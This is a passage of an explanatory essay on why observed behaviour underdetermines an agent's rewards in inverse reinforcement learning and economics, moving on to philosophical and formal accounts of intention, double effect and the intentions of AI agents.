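When v(B) is 0, nothing that happens in B matters to her, and she prefers going to staying for its own sake, by 1.39. When v(B) is 1.54, she is indifferent between the two acts themselves and goes only for the sake of B. When v(B) is 10, she strongly dislikes going, which has a reward of −9.22, against −1.61 for staying. She goes anyway because B then gives her a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 when she arrives and 9 when discounted back to A. When v(B) is −10, she dislikes being in B but enjoys the trip enough to go anyway.

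In all four cases the Q-value of going is −0.22 and that of staying is −1.61, so she goes 80% of the time. With enough observations, an onlooker can use this frequency to estimate the total advantage of going, 1.39, as precisely as they like. They can't use it to work out how that total divides between the act and its consequences, so they can't tell whether she wants the act as an end or endures it as a means.

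Some methods make the division implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that v is the same in every state, as in the second row of the table. Many IRL methods thus assume that the demonstrator is "myopic", choosing actions only for their immediate reward. A myopic reading fits the behaviour of someone who plans years ahead just as well as that of someone who never plans.

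### The same result in economics

Economists reached this point earlier, with a model called *dynamic discrete choice*. In John Rust's study of bus engines, a maintenance superintendent repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace a bus's engine, and the state is the mileage since the last replacement. The model represents temporary preferences that only he can see as a random "shock" to each action, and he picks the action with the highest sum of Q-value and shock. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, his choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal agent.

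Two different motives could have produced the same maintenance log, in which replacement becomes more likely as the mileage rises. The superintendent may have foreseen breakdowns and wanted to avoid their cost, or he may have given no thought to the future and simply taken more satisfaction in replacing an engine the older it was.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) noted in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that Rust had shown in 1994 that dynamic discrete decision models are in general not identified, and they set out to derive the exact degree of underidentification. According to Kang, they found that any two payoff functions that lead to the same choice probabilities, with the same transitions and discount factor, differ by a potential-shaping term. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents almost two decades later. Economists usually resolve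 the ambiguity by fixing in advance the payoff of one reference action in each state.

The discount factor is also unknown. Theorem 1 works for any γ below 1, so for every discount factor, some rewards explain the observed choices perfectly. In the example with two states, suppose the onlooker knows that B gives a reward of 1 per step and keeps v(A) at 0. If γ is 0.9, B is worth 10 and the reward for going is −9.22. If γ is 0.5, B is worth 2 and the reward for going is −1.22. A patient agent who hates the trip and an impatient one who mildly dislikes it both go 80% of the time. Abbring and Daljord (2020) call it well known that choice data do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions. The value researchers fix for it therefore affects the tastes they estimate.

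### Rewards that depend on where she lands

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, written R(s, a, s′), the onlooker faces another ambiguity. On the muddy day in the earlier example, crossing the flower bed takes the walker to the station with probability 0.9 and leaves her stuck in the mud at the gate with probability 0.1. She might get a reward of 10 for reaching the station and 0 for getting stuck, 9 for either outcome because she likes the attempt, or 0 for reaching the station and 90 for getting stuck. The average is 9 in all three cases, and only the average affects whether she crosses. The neighbour can see on which mornings she gets stuck, but she doesn't choose those mornings, so he can't infer from her choices how she feels about getting stuck.

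Skalse and colleagues call a change of this sort *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same. They show in Theorem 3.3 that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping, and that the policy of an agent who maximises causal entropy leaves the same ambiguity. The two agents differ slightly, in that the Boltzmann-rational one weighs actions as if it will act optimally from the next step on, while the other accounts for the randomness of its own later choices. If rewards cannot depend on the next state, S′-redistribution is impossible and only potential shaping remains, as in Theorem 1.

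Letting rewards depend on the next state also changes the kind of ambiguity that shaping creates. If the shaping term uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, the result of Ng, Harada and Russell applies in every environment, and the ambiguity is representational. The formula for f instead averages the potential over the next states, using the transition probabilities of the observed environment, and includes that average in the reward for the action. The correct average would differ in another environment, so two such rewards can lead to different behaviour there, and the ambiguity is experimental.

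Erratic agents do have one clear advantage for an observer. The perfect agent in the corridor never entered the side room D, so an observer could assume almost anything about the rewards inside. A soft-optimal agent takes every action some of the time, so it eventually visits every state it can reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that a record of its movements is then as informative as its policy, except about rewards it has no way of reaching. Visiting every reachable state can take a very long time, though. With λ = 1 and two actions, the agent takes one that is worse by 20 about once in 500 million tries.

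### What the candidates agree on

The simplest reward that fits is the logarithm of the policy, which the formula gives when λ = 1 and v is zero everywhere. Van der Laan and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the true reward. It can serve this purpose without describing what the agent wants, because potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point, so differences in value between policies are the same under all the rewards that fit.

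In the two-state table, for example, an agent who starts from A and always goes earns a total of −0.22 under each of the four rewards, leaving aside the entropy bonus. One who always stays earns −1.61 at every step, for a total of −16.09. The onlooker can therefore say that always staying would earn her 15.87 less than always going, by her own reward, although he doesn't know whether she likes going.

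The candidate rewards also imply the same choices if someone removes one of her options, as when a hospital restricts which treatments its doctors may choose. Removing an option and changing nothing else would therefore not help anyone tell the candidates apart. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate the effect of such a restriction, with valid confidence intervals, without settling on one reward. If the remaining actions no longer lead where they did before, or the discount factor changes, the candidates can imply different choices. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines her reward up to a constant.

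Theorem 1 assumes a finite list of states and actions, but the position of a robot's arm varies continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the results on identifiability to continuous spaces. It also covers the case where the agent faces a fixed number of steps and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "arrived" or "flowers trampled". The paper proves that the squared error in the estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs, so ten times the data cuts the squared error to about a tenth. When the environment is deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

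That guarantee assumes that every change in the weights would alter the agent's behaviour at least slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if some changes have no effect, they are the same changes whatever the true weights are, and that their analysis still works for everything else. The onlooker then learns quickly about the combinations of weights that affect the agent's choices, but never about the others.

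## Why an effect that always accompanies the goal cannot be separated from it

Some changes to the weights in a reward function never alter what an agent does, so an observer cannot detect them by watching her. If an effect occurs whenever the agent reaches her goal, the observer can always move weight from the goal to the effect, and the new reward function will predict the same behaviour as the old one.

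### Weights and totals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

where each φ is something the onlooker can measure and each w is how much the agent cares about it. Abbeel and Ng built their method on a simple consequence. Let μ₁(π) be the expected total of feature 1 under policy π, with later occurrences discounted as usual. The worth of the whole policy to the agent is then

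J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + …

Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value, whatever the reward weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert by matching the expert's totals, without knowing the weights.

Only the differences between policies give information about the weights themselves. A single choice between two options gives one such difference, which is not enough to determine two weights.

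### Only the combination matters

Write G(π) for the expected total of the goal under policy π, E(π) for the expected total of the effect, and O(π) for the worth of everything else, such as effort. Then

J(π) = w_goal G(π) + w_effect E(π) + O(π)

Now suppose that, under every policy open to the agent, the effect's total is a fixed multiple of the goal's total, plus a constant:

E(π) = cG(π) + d

If the walker tramples one flower bed at the moment of each arrival, c is 1 and d is 0. If she tramples it one step earlier, discounting makes the trampling count slightly more than the arrival, and with γ = 0.9 the multiple c is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Substituting for E(π) gives

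J(π) = (w_goal + c·w_effect) G(π) + O(π) + d·w_effect

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policies have the highest worth, and an optimal agent picks one of those. The two weights therefore influence her choice only through the sum w_goal + c·w_effect. If the onlooker raises w_effect by any amount x and lowers w_goal by cx, exactly the same policies remain optimal.

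The argument also applies to individual choices. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) restates Ng and Russell's condition in terms of features. If an optimal agent takes action a instead of b in state s, the weighted difference between the feature totals that follow a and those that follow b can't be negative. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses a condition of this form to determine what people can learn about a robot's priorities from examples of its behaviour. When the effect always accompanies the goal, its entry in that difference is c times the goal's entry, so each inequality constrains only the combination of their weights.

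This step needs the link to hold from state s onward, not only from the start, and it does in every state she can reach. If two plans are identical until she gets to s, their totals differ only in what happens after s, so the difference in the effect must be c times the difference in the goal. The multiple c is the same in every state, but the constant d can vary. For example, someone who has just crossed the bed and can't turn back will arrive without any further trampling, so for her d is −c.

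In Gleave and Toyer's formulation, a soft-optimal agent maximises J(π) plus λ times the entropy of her choices. The entropy depends on the policy, not the weights, so the constant drops out as before. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, moving weight from goal to effect adds the same amount to every Q-value in a state, and her probabilities depend only on the gaps between Q-values. An observer can therefore use her slips and hesitations to estimate w_goal + c·w_effect more precisely, but not to tell how that sum is split between the goal and the effect.

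More data don't help either, because any two pairs of weights with the same combination give every observed action the same probability.

Moving weight between the goal and the effect turns out to be a case of potential shaping. If d(s) is the constant for state s, the link implies

φ_effect(s, a) = c·φ_goal(s, a) + d(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s′)

Raising w_effect by x and lowering w_goal by cx therefore adds the shaping term x·d(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x·d(s′) to the reward. This term is zero when d is zero everywhere, as it is when the goal and the effect occur at the same moment. The two pairs of weights then produce exactly the same reward function, although one describes a woman who wants to catch a train and the other a woman who wants to ruin a garden.

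### The garden in numbers

To see what the neighbour can and can't learn, give the walker a single choice each morning, with no discounting. Staying at home is worth 0. The short path takes her to the station, tramples the flowers and costs her 1 in effort. The long path takes her there without trampling anything and costs 3. The neighbour knows these costs, and they fix the units. Their worth to her is:

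- home: 0
- short path: w_goal + w_effect − 1
- long path: w_goal − 3

Suppose first that there is no long path. If she is optimal and takes the short one, the neighbour learns only that w_goal + w_effect is at least 1. If she is soft-optimal with λ = 1, he can work out the sum from how often she goes. If she stays at home on 12% of mornings, the odds of going are about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the short path is worth 2 more than home, and the two weights add up to 3. Each row of the table fits that record perfectly.

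| Attitude to the flowers | w_goal | w_effect | Short path | Long path | Short walks per long walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of trampling | 6 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Mild dislike | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Indifference | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Liking, as much as arriving | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 33 |
| The flowers are all she wants | 0 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 148 |

If an optimal agent still takes the short path when the long one is also open, then w_goal + w_effect − 1 ≥ w_goal − 3. The goal's weight cancels, leaving w_effect ≥ −2. This rules out only the first of the five rows, so she may like trampling, not care about it, or dislike it by at most 2, the extra penalty for the detour.

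For a soft-optimal agent, the last column is enough to determine w_effect. The odds of her taking the short path over the long one are exp(w_effect + 2), so w_effect = ln(odds) − 2. If she takes the short path 2.7 times as often as the long one, ln(odds) is about 1 and w_effect is about −1.

As in the corridor, getting that number may take a long time. If the long path had a cost of 10 instead of 3, an indifferent walker would take it about once in 22 years of daily walks.

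### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian neighbour starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it as he watches. Suppose he begins with independent standard normal distributions for w_goal and w_effect. While only the short path is open, he learns that the two weights add up to 3.

Under his prior, the sum and the difference of the two weights each have variance 2. They are uncorrelated, because their covariance is the variance of one weight minus the variance of the other, which is zero. For normal distributions this makes them independent, so learning the sum gives him no information about the difference. After he learns the sum, his mean for each weight moves to 1.5 and the variance of each falls from 1 to 0.5, but the variance of the difference is still 2.

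He nevertheless now gives less than a 2% chance that she dislikes trampling the flowers, down from even odds, although he has observed nothing specific to flowers. His confidence comes from treating the two motives as equally likely to be strong, so that a large sum suggests that both are large. If he had initially thought that people rarely care about flower beds one way or the other, and given w_effect a standard deviation of 0.1, the same record would have left him with a mean of 0.03 for it and 2.97 for arriving. For any prior, the record doesn't change what he believes about the split given a particular sum.

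Programs that return a single answer also have to split the total between the two weights. In the method that Gleave and Toyer derive, the program compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals its current reward would produce, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap. For an accompanying effect, the gap is always c times the goal's gap, so when c = 1 both weights change by the same amount. A program that starts with both weights at 0 ends with 1.5 and 1.5, while one that starts with 2 for arriving and −2 for trampling ends with 3.5 and −0.5. Both answers fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the first implies that the walker likes trampling flowers and the second implies that the walker dislikes it.

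Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a related problem, in which demonstrations don't show whether a person cares about something. A person shows a robot how to carry a cup across a table, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, each feature has a weight and a level of attention, and behaviour depends on the product of the two. When the attention is close to zero, any weight gives the observed data the same likelihood. Their program looks for neglected features, which tend to vary more between demonstrations than features the person attends to, and asks her about them. This extra variation is missing when an effect always accompanies the goal. Every short walk to the station tramples the bed, whether or not the walker cares about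 it, so the amount of trampling varies no more than the arrivals do.

### Where the link holds

How much an observer can learn depends on how widely the goal and the effect occur together. They may do so only in the behaviour observed so far, in every option the agent has, in every environment anyone could build, or by definition.

When the long path is open and the walker never takes it, the neighbour always sees arriving and trampling together, even though she could have separated them. The proof doesn't apply here, because the long path has a different ratio of trampling to arriving. Her choice of the short path lets the neighbour put a limit on w_effect, which depends on how much reward she would lose by taking the long path, leaving trampling aside. If she would lose only 0.1, her dislike of trampling could be at most 0.1.

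Other options she declines put other limits on the weights. Suppose she could step onto the bed and go straight home, also at a cost of 1. That would be worth w_effect − 1 to her, so if she prefers to go on to the station, w_goal is not negative. If she wanted only the flowers, she would be indifferent between the two, so the neighbour still can't rule that out.

In Brown and Niekum's example of a small grid with white and grey cells, how much a demonstration reveals about the reward depends on the options available to the agent. One demonstration avoids the grey cell, which shows that grey is no better than white but leaves open that the two are equally bad. A demonstration starting in the top right corner would have narrowed the possible reward weights as much as the agent's entire policy does.

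When only the short path is open, the link holds in every option, so the proof applies in full. Considering what she declined doesn't help the neighbour, because staying at home involves neither arriving nor trampling. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to it. The paper studies imitation, not reward inference, but the algebra is similar. The robot's inputs have a "null space", a set of changes to its weights that make no difference to any action in the training data, so infinitely many weights fit "regardless of how many demonstrations the human provides". The wrong weights do no harm as long as the bowl stays beside the cup.

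Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a case of this kind in which the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. They first gave their programs corrections to the robot's movements. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of the programs learned that only the laptop mattered. They all penalized the area around both objects. The researchers then broke this link by keeping the robot's motion fixed and moving the laptop instead. One program learned something close to the right answer, two others penalized too wide an area, and an older method never connected the penalty with the laptop.

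The same ambiguity arises when people set the reward and a machine learns from it. In the video game CoinRun, the player normally starts at the left end of a level and finds a coin at the right end, so getting the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained this way ran to the end of the level even when the coin was in the middle, and typically ignored the coin. A fairly small change to the training prevented this. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level later found them anywhere.

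A link can also hold in every environment an experimenter can build. Amin and Singh distinguish an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities from one who has a restricted set of environments and can at best try them all. In their tests, the experimenter could put up walls in a maze but couldn't make a single step carry the agent from a bottom corner to a top one. Suppose the neighbour can put up fences and open paths, but the flowers grow in a ring around the station. She has to trample them to reach it in every layout he can build, so these experiments can't separate the two weights.

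This also requires the multiple c to be the same in every layout. If he could make the ring twice as wide, so that each arrival did twice the damage, her choices would depend on w_goal + 2w_effect instead. Suppose the first layout gives w_goal + w_effect = 3 and the second gives w_goal + 2w_effect = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w_effect = −1, and so w_goal = 4, which tells him how she feels about trampling flowers even though she has never arrived without doing it.

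Sometimes the ratio between an effect and the goal it accompanies is fixed by chemistry. When carbon burns completely, every 12 grams produce 44 grams of carbon dioxide in any fireplace. An observer therefore can't vary the ratio to find out whether someone who likes burning charcoal also values the gas for its own sake. The observer doesn't need to know this to predict how much charcoal she will burn, because the ratio will be the same in her next fireplace.

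In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove a result for the extreme case, in which c is zero. They consider an "exogenous" variable, which changes over time without any influence from the agent, such as the weather. The walker may love sunshine, but she gets the same amount of it whatever she does, so its weight in her reward has no effect on her choices. With such a variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the weather differs between their environments. The result would not apply if she could move to a sunnier town, because the weather she gets would then depend on her actions.

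Finally, an effect may accompany the goal by definition. When someone beats an opponent at chess, the opponent loses to her, and no one can describe a game in which only one of these happens. Watching her play can therefore reveal only the sum of the weights on winning and on the opponent's losing to her. People seem to differ over which of the two they enjoy, although one might conclude that they are a single effect with two names. Which one a person enjoys matters again for the ethics of intention.

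Rolland and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which two experts in different environments determine the feature weights, but it assumes that the features are linearly independent. This means that no weighted sum of the features is zero for every state and action unless all the weights are zero. Two features that coincide everywhere violate this assumption because their difference is always zero, and adding experts doesn't change that.

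### The reward of a state and the reward of a feature

Even an onlooker who knows the reward of every state may not know which feature of a state produces it. In Amin and Singh's analysis, an experimenter who can freely choose the transition probabilities can measure the reward of every state to any precision, apart from the units and an added constant. Suppose the neighbour does this and finds that "in the station, flowers flat" has a reward of 3, compared with 0 for "at home, flowers intact". The 3 is again w_goal + w_effect. If his list has no state in which she is in the station and the flowers are intact, he still cannot tell how much of the 3 comes from each term.

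He could extend the list of states. If "in the station, flowers intact" turned out to have a reward of 4, then w_effect would be −1, assuming that the two features add up. But flattening the flowers also angers the gardener. To find out whether the agent minds the damage or the anger, he needs a state in which the flowers are flat but the gardener is away and never finds out. Other properties, such as the condition of the agent's shoes, could then raise the same problem. With n states, at most n features can be linearly independent, but there is no limit to the number of properties a state can have. Refining the list lets him answer one question at a time, and only if the agent can be in the new states.

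Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, raise the same issue in the theory of choice. The classical theory explains a choice by a ranking of the options, whereas Dietrich and List treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to the person choosing. In their example, a shopper prefers a low-fat cherry yoghurt to a full-fat, artificially sweetened vanilla one. The ranking doesn't show whether the fat, the fruit or the sweetener made the difference, and it is little help in predicting her choice when offered a yoghurt not yet ranked. Someone who knew which properties mattered to her could make that prediction from the new yoghurt's combination of properties. Dietrich and List add that different properties may matter to the same person in different contexts, such as when something has made her think about her diet. An experiment that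 separates two properties may therefore also change how much she cares about them.

*What matters and how it matters* (2017) applies this approach to moral theories and calls the corresponding problem the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". Two theories can agree about which acts are permissible but disagree about which properties of the acts make them permissible.

### Should the simpler description win?

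Most people would say that the walker is going to the station to catch a train. They might defend this as the simplest explanation, because it fits everything the neighbour has seen with only one motive, and adding feelings about flowers would not make it fit any better.

Simplicity counts against some of the candidates. A w_goal of 4 with a w_effect of −1 needs two motives, while "she only wants the flowers" needs one. But the most innocent explanation and the most hostile each need only one motive, so simplicity cannot decide between them.

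A tie-breaking rule can make matters worse. Suppose the neighbour prefers the pair of weights with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. If he counts each trampled bed as one unit, putting all the weight on arriving or all of it on trampling gives the same total of 3. If he counts flowers instead, at 200 to a bed, c becomes 200 and the condition is w_goal + 200w_effect = 3. A weight of just 0.015 per flower and nothing for arriving now satisfies it. Following the rule, he concludes that she comes to trample the flowers, although he has changed only the unit in which he counts the damage.

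*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" both perfectly described what earned the reward. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour as the simpler property.

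Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to find out why. One hundred of these had the same training on a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it sees. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Yellow on a screen mixes red and green light, and the agents received the picture as separate red, green and blue channels. An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the choice was arbitrary. On a black background, where both channels showed the line clearly, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

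Red and green are equally simple, so simplicity can't explain the choice between them. "Colour is simpler than shape" doesn't describe what the agents had learned either, since many of them responded to a single colour channel and not to yellow as people see it. The channels accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the agents' apparent preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also acknowledge that their maze may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything general. Still, agents with the same rewards and training procedure ended up pursuing different things.

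Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result about a harder problem, in which the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is and has to split her behaviour into a reward and a way of planning. They show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true split from others that would lead to very bad decisions by the agent's own standards. Their theorem doesn't directly cover the neighbour's case, because he knows how the walker chooses and lacks only her weights. But his best reason for thinking she wants to catch a train is still what he already knows about why people go to stations.

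## From reward to intention: ends, means and by-products

Even if the neighbour knew both of the walker's reward weights, he might not be able to tell the gardener whether the walker tramples the flowers on purpose, because an effect being rewarded is not the same as it being intended.

Someone who has a bad tooth pulled intends the extraction, though she dreads it. In the corridor, an agent who wants to reach C intends to go through B, whether her reward for B is 0.5, 0 or −5. The reward for a by-product can also be positive, zero or negative. A man who cycles to work to save money may enjoy the exercise, not care about it or hate it. If he would cycle for the money alone, the exercise is a by-product in all three cases.

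### Actions under a description

Most later work on intention starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). She pointed out that a single action has many true descriptions, and that a person may do it intentionally under some but not others. In her example, a man working a pump handle is moving his arm, pumping, filling the cistern of a house and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can say he is filling the cistern. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that such answers reverse the order in which the agent reasons from his end to his means. If the man doesn't know about the poison, "I am poisoning them" is not among his answers.

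The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who learns that the water he is pumping into a house is poisoned, but keeps pumping because someone is paying him. He poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths. So a person can do something intentionally without intending it. A neighbour who says that the walker tramples the flowers intentionally may mean only that the walker knows she is trampling them.

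### Signs of an intention

Michael Bratman makes the same distinction in *Two Faces of Intention*, using the example of a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down his sneakers. If the runner also intends to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there on time, but he won't plan how to wear down the sneakers. If they are wearing down less than he expected, he won't look for a rougher road. Even if they are a family heirloom and he thinks about them as he runs, he still doesn't intend to wear them down, although he does so intentionally.

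Bratman argues that a rational person's intentions must also be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, because she uses them to coordinate her plans. The walker can't rationally intend to trample the flowers and also plan to help the gardener move them to a safer place, but she can make that plan if she merely foresees the trampling.

A third sign is that the agent adjusts when the effect fails to occur. If the gardener lays boards over the bed, a walker who only wants to catch her train crosses the boards, while one who wants to trample the flowers looks for a gap. But this sign is not fully reliable. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once who knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He aims at each target and corrects his aim, so he is trying to hit each one. If he intended to hit each, his intentions would be inconsistent with his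 beliefs, yet he isn't being irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can try to do something, and do it intentionally, without strictly intending it.

The neighbour has seen none of these signs. They show up in her plans, which he can't see, or on mornings when she either arrives or tramples, but not both, and there have been no such mornings.

### Double effect

The distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects matters most in ethics, where it underlies the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with the idea, which he used to defend killing in self-defence. In Joseph Mangan's well-known formulation, the act must be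 good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

Bratman's standard illustration, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, has two bombers. Terror Bomber bombs a school to terrorise the enemy's population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school beside it. Both kill the same children and contribute equally to victory, but only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

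The two men could have the same reward function. Suppose each gives victory a reward of 100 and the children's deaths a reward of −50. Terror Bomber hates the deaths as much as Strategic Bomber does, but he intends them because they are his means to victory. Their plans differ in the causal route from the bombs to victory. To infer what agents intend, an observer therefore needs to know how they believe their actions work, as well as what they want.

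Criminal law often uses a broader definition of intent that includes some by-products. The appendix to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a paper on the intentions of AI systems, summarises Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft may not want to kill the passengers, but Ashton's account still treats their deaths as "indirectly" intended. The formal definitions below concern direct intent, which covers only ends and means.

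### Acting because of an effect

Frances Kamm argues that there is a third possibility between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. In her example, a woman wants to give a party for fun but wouldn't do so if she had to clean up alone. She foresees that her guests will feel indebted and help. She gives the party *because* they will feel indebted, which removes her objection to giving it, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Kamm calls her revised principle the doctrine of triple effect.

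Suppose the fun is worth 10 and cleaning up alone is worth −12. The party is then worth 10 with help and −2 without it, while having no party is worth 0. The guests' sense of debt makes the difference between giving the party and not giving it, so any definition of intention based on effects that "make the difference" has to deal with this case.

### Taking an outcome away

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, define intention with an influence diagram. This is a chart of the agent's decisions, the states of affairs they affect and the sources of utility (the worth of an outcome to the agent), with arrows for causal influence. The definition works in three steps:

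1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. Find the best outcome that the agent can foresee from that plan, weighing each possible outcome's utility by its probability.
3. Remove parts of the diagram and work out the best plan again. The agent intends the smallest sets of foreseen results whose removal changes the plan.

Their main cases are versions of the trolley problem. In the *side-track* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Saving the five is worth 5, the man's death is worth −1, and throwing the switch itself has a value slightly below 0. Throwing the switch is then worth about 4 in total, and doing nothing is worth 0. If we remove the man from the diagram, throwing the switch is worth about 5 and is still the best plan, so his death is a side effect that the agent does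 not intend. If we instead remove the five, throwing the switch is worth about −1 and she leaves it alone, so she intends to save them.

In the *loop-track* case, the side track curves back to the main track, so a diverted trolley will still reach the five people unless it hits the man and stops. The best plan changes if we remove the collision, because throwing the switch no longer saves anyone, but it stays the same if we keep the collision and remove only the death. By this definition, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. The same number of people die as in the side-track case, yet earlier research found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in the loop. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intended collision explains this.

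They also wanted to model how an onlooker who doesn't know what an agent wants infers the agent's intentions. They gave 100 people recruited online a story in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The story had 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also rated on a slider whether he believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones mattered.

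In every version, participants were more likely to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill, although the same act did both. They were most likely to infer that he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother.

The model reaches similar judgements by starting with a low probability that Hank wants anyone dead. In the fitted version, there is a 10% chance that he wants as many deaths as possible. If he doesn't, there is a 5% chance, separately for each track, that he wants the people on it dead. If we ignore the model's random variation, a man who wants to save everyone he can would turn the trolley from five strangers towards one, but so would a man who wants to save the five and is glad to see the one die. So if Hank does this, the probability that he wanted the death stays at 5%. If he instead turns the trolley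 from one stranger towards five, the probability rises to 100%, because only a man who wants the five dead would do that.

The full model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 in a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five. The fit is close, but the same answers were used to set the parameters. People's answers may also depend on more than intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. They may say that someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman intends his death if the aim is to save a rare wildflower, but not if it is to save five people. The model derives moral judgements from intentions, but Knobe's results suggest that moral judgements also affect which intentions people attribute to others.

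### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace removal with a different thought experiment. Suppose the agent could do something else and still get a particular effect of her actual choice. If the alternative would then be at least as good for her, she made her actual choice in order to get that effect.

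Sometimes only a group of effects passes this test. Louis plants a bomb where two people he wants dead are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb for the other, so neither death passes alone. If both were certain to die, he wouldn't plant it. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of effects that passes, and Louis intends everything in it.

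The answer also depends on the alternative. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if it is a second job at the same pay that he was expected to take. Similarly, the walker may cross the bed to arrive if the alternative is staying at home, and to save effort if the alternative is going round.

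*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he values the money at 10, the trouble of starting the fire at −1, his regret about the car at −2 and doing nothing at 0, then the fire is worth 7 to him overall.

- If he were certain to get the money without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 10. That is at least 7, so he intends to get the money.
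- If the car were certain to be wrecked without a fire, doing nothing would be worth −2. That is less than 7, so he doesn't intend to wreck the car.

Now suppose that Bob dislikes Alice and gets 0.5 from the loss of her car. The fire is then worth 9.5 to him, and he would still stay at home if the money were guaranteed. He gets a reward from the loss of the car, but he doesn't intend it. If he gets 2 from it instead, the fire is worth 11, and he would start it even if the money were guaranteed, just to destroy the car. He then intends both the money and the loss of the car. He intends the damage only if his pleasure in it is greater than the trouble of causing it.

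Ward and colleagues changed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account in several ways. On the earlier account, there are *variables* an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives, and she intends them to take the best value she considers possible. Ward and colleagues object using the example of a program that recommends videos and earns utility when the user keeps watching. The program's best possible outcome is that the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, although the program can't make this happen. The earlier account therefore implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep.

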